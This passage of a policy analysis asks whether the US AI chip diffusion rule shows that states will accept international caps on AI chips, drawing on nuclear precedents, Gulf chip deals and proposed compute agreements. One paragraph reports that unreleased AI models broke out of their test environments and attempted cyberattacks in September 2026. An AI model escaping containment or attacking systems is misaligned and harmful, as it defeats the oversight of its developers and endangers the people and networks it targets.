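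The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer parallel, because its members set conditions on what they sell without needing the buyers' agreement. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, traces the group to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States. Both had been supplied for peaceful use, and the main suppliers responded by coordinating their controls. India regained access to civilian nuclear trade through an agreement with the United States in 2008, 34 years after the test. Goswami concludes that countries such as India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building up their own capabilities. That advantage took decades to become visible, so the diffusion rule's four months were too short to show a similar effect.

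Goswami also sorts such regimes by how much control the suppliers have over the supply chain and how closely they cooperate. Nuclear controls rank high on both. The diffusion rule would be what he calls a "fragile bloc", like past controls on supercomputers, because the United States had great control over AI chips but wrote the rule alone. A state outside such a regime can hope to find another supplier, so it is less likely to accept limits than it would be under a joint regime.

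The protests are fair evidence that allies dislike being ranked below other allies, but weak evidence about whether those allies would have accepted the limit. Governments had good reason to protest whatever they meant to do later, because a new president was reviewing the rule and complaining had no downside and might have won them a better ranking. Harithas himself expected the capped countries to comply in public and resent the rule in private.

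The rule also did not mention that a country could move up to the exempt group, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2025. That prospect might have made a lower rank easier to accept. Carnegie wanted future agreements to offer it openly, partly to counter the impression that the United States meant to exclude the Global South for good. Harithas proposed an intermediate tier, with larger allowances for countries that agreed to enforce export controls more strictly, and a yearly revision of the caps. If the rule had included a published route upwards, Poland might have worked to meet the conditions, or it might have gone on objecting to having to qualify when Germany did not.

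### Conditions in exchange for chips

The Gulf states' conduct suggests a more hopeful reading, that states will accept limits if they can bargain over them. Before the diffusion rule existed, G42 cut its Chinese ties to get chips. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar later accepted security and reporting requirements, and Qatar agreed to an official total for the whole country. Foreign monitoring of a data centre arguably intrudes more on a state's sovereignty than a cap on its imports does. On this view, the mistake in the diffusion rule was to announce a number before negotiating it.

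Some states have shown that they will accept conditions, since they did so under two American administrations with very different approaches. But the bargaining rested on earlier controls, because a government that cannot import chips without a licence has a reason to accept the licence's terms. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chip restrictions of 2023 and later measures, including the diffusion rule, significantly shaped the regulatory environment in which the Gulf partnerships emerged.

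The Gulf agreements are much weaker evidence that states would accept caps than that they would accept conditions, because the Gulf states accepted conditions to get more chips, and a cap would leave a state with fewer. Qatar's total is many times the old country cap, and it is far from clear that Qatar would have bought more by 2028 without the agreement. The limit on G42's purchases came closer to restricting what the company could buy, but BIS soon lifted it. These buyers could also offer investment on a scale that most capped countries could not.

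India's conduct does not clearly support either reading. In February 2026 it joined the American-led Pax Silica group. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, noted that the promised access to American technology had so far come with no licensing requirements, and he expected India to keep hedging against a crippling dependence on the United States. He thought that if India did shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons, as it had with Huawei's network equipment. A state's acceptance of a condition it already favours is weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit on its chips.

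The Gulf agreements may be more useful as evidence about inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Several states have now agreed to let a foreign government check how they protect and use their chips. But the United States is the seller and can stop the next shipment, and the buyers have no matching right to inspect American data centres. Inspection between rivals would be much harder to agree on, because China and the United States would have to open their sites to each other or to a common agency.

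### A limit that costs the supplier's own companies

The episode bears most directly on the United States' own willingness to accept caps. Its government adopted a limit, its chip and cloud companies fought it, and the next administration dropped it before the compliance date. Goswami observes that support for denying technology to others tends to fade as costs accumulate while the benefits stay intangible. In this case, support faded before most of the costs had begun. The later administration's own draft of a worldwide rule, from February 2026, lasted 15 days, which suggests that the Biden administration's design was not the only problem.

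Because the presidency changed hands, the rule's withdrawal is weaker evidence about states' willingness to accept caps than it appears. Biden's officials published the rule a week before they left office, so they never had to defend it through a year of lost orders, and their successors had no stake in its success. The same companies might have failed to get the rule withdrawn if Biden's administration had stayed in office to enforce it.

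The United States also had no obligation to any other state to keep the cap, and BIS did not have to give anyone notice before withdrawing it. Finke recommends that a country leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice so that the others can respond before they fall behind. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A government may find it harder to abandon a limit that a rival has accepted in return, since the rival would then abandon its own.

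Other American restrictions have lasted longer. The controls on China date from 2022, and Nvidia has lost a great deal of business to them under both presidents, although the policy of January 2026 loosened them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimates that the new ceiling of 50 percent of American sales could let China acquire almost 900,000 H200 equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The licence requirements that BIS imposed on five more countries in November 2026 did not apply to American buyers, as Morrison Foerster points out.

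The government has also acted directly against an American company. Its order led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. The order covered only foreign users, but according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off Americans too. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

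Judging by these cases, American restrictions last longest when they target a rival, and the government will accept high costs for a while when it sees an acute danger. The diffusion rule asked American companies to give up sales to friendly countries to reduce a more distant risk. Its withdrawal is moderately strong evidence that the United States will not keep up such a limit on its own. It is much weaker evidence about whether the United States would keep up a limit on China, or one that China had also accepted.

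### Equal limits between rivals

On equal limits the episode offers almost no evidence, because nobody offered China a limit that would also have bound the United States.

Such a limit would raise a difficulty that the diffusion rule never did. Based on the two countries' shares of large AI clusters in March 2025, an equal ceiling at China's level would have required the United States to give up four-fifths of its capacity. A freeze at existing levels would have required no American cuts but would have held China to a fifth of the American total. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

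More recent events are better evidence of states' willingness to accept caps than what happened to the diffusion rule. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI, after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Trump refused, saying America must stay ahead of China. Xi Jinping used a summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led network of open-source AI for developing economies. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the US and China might be out of reach. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

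Trump's refusal does not settle the question permanently either. If Finke is right that states accepted nuclear inspections because they feared nuclear war, their willingness to limit AI chips should depend on how dangerous they think AI is. Governments' statements in January 2025 would then be a poor guide to their position after a serious AI accident, and the same may be true of Trump's statement in September 2026.

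### The rule in proposals for international limits

The diffusion rule seems to have had little influence on proposals for international limits on AI chips, which mostly take their precedents from arms control. Finke's precedents are treaties that states chose to join, including the NPT, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and agreements on biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which appeared while the rule was still in force, proposes to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as an example of how states coordinate such controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button", does list the rule among its references.

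Belfield's plan, written in September 2024 before the rule existed, resembles the rule most closely. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", which would build on the existing export controls, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Access to chips would reward good conduct, as it was meant to under BIS's government assurances. But the agency, rather than the United States, would set the test, and a state that passed would not face a cap merely because of its rank.

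*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes START as a model and would bind every party, including the United States. Its members would have to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents and open it to monitoring. The diffusion rule would have let one buyer import more than 100 times that amount each year without a licence. The draft agreement is far more intrusive than the rule, but it restricts what owners may do with their chips and sets no national quotas. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which would cap chip production. The measures they list for the eight also include registries, inspections and limits on training, but no ceiling on what a country may hold.

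*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and as dependent on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the measures would work technically. They do not assess friction over sovereignty, which was the source of the diffusion rule's trouble with foreign governments.

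The rule is most relevant to the export controls on AI chips that three of the eight proposals include. The draft based on START would add sanctions and visa bans as means of pressure. A state that stayed outside such an agreement would face a limit set by its suppliers without its consent, much as Poland and India did in January 2025. Their reaction suggests that even friendly governments would resent such a limit. The diffusion rule did not last long enough to show whether they would then join, hold out or look for other suppliers.
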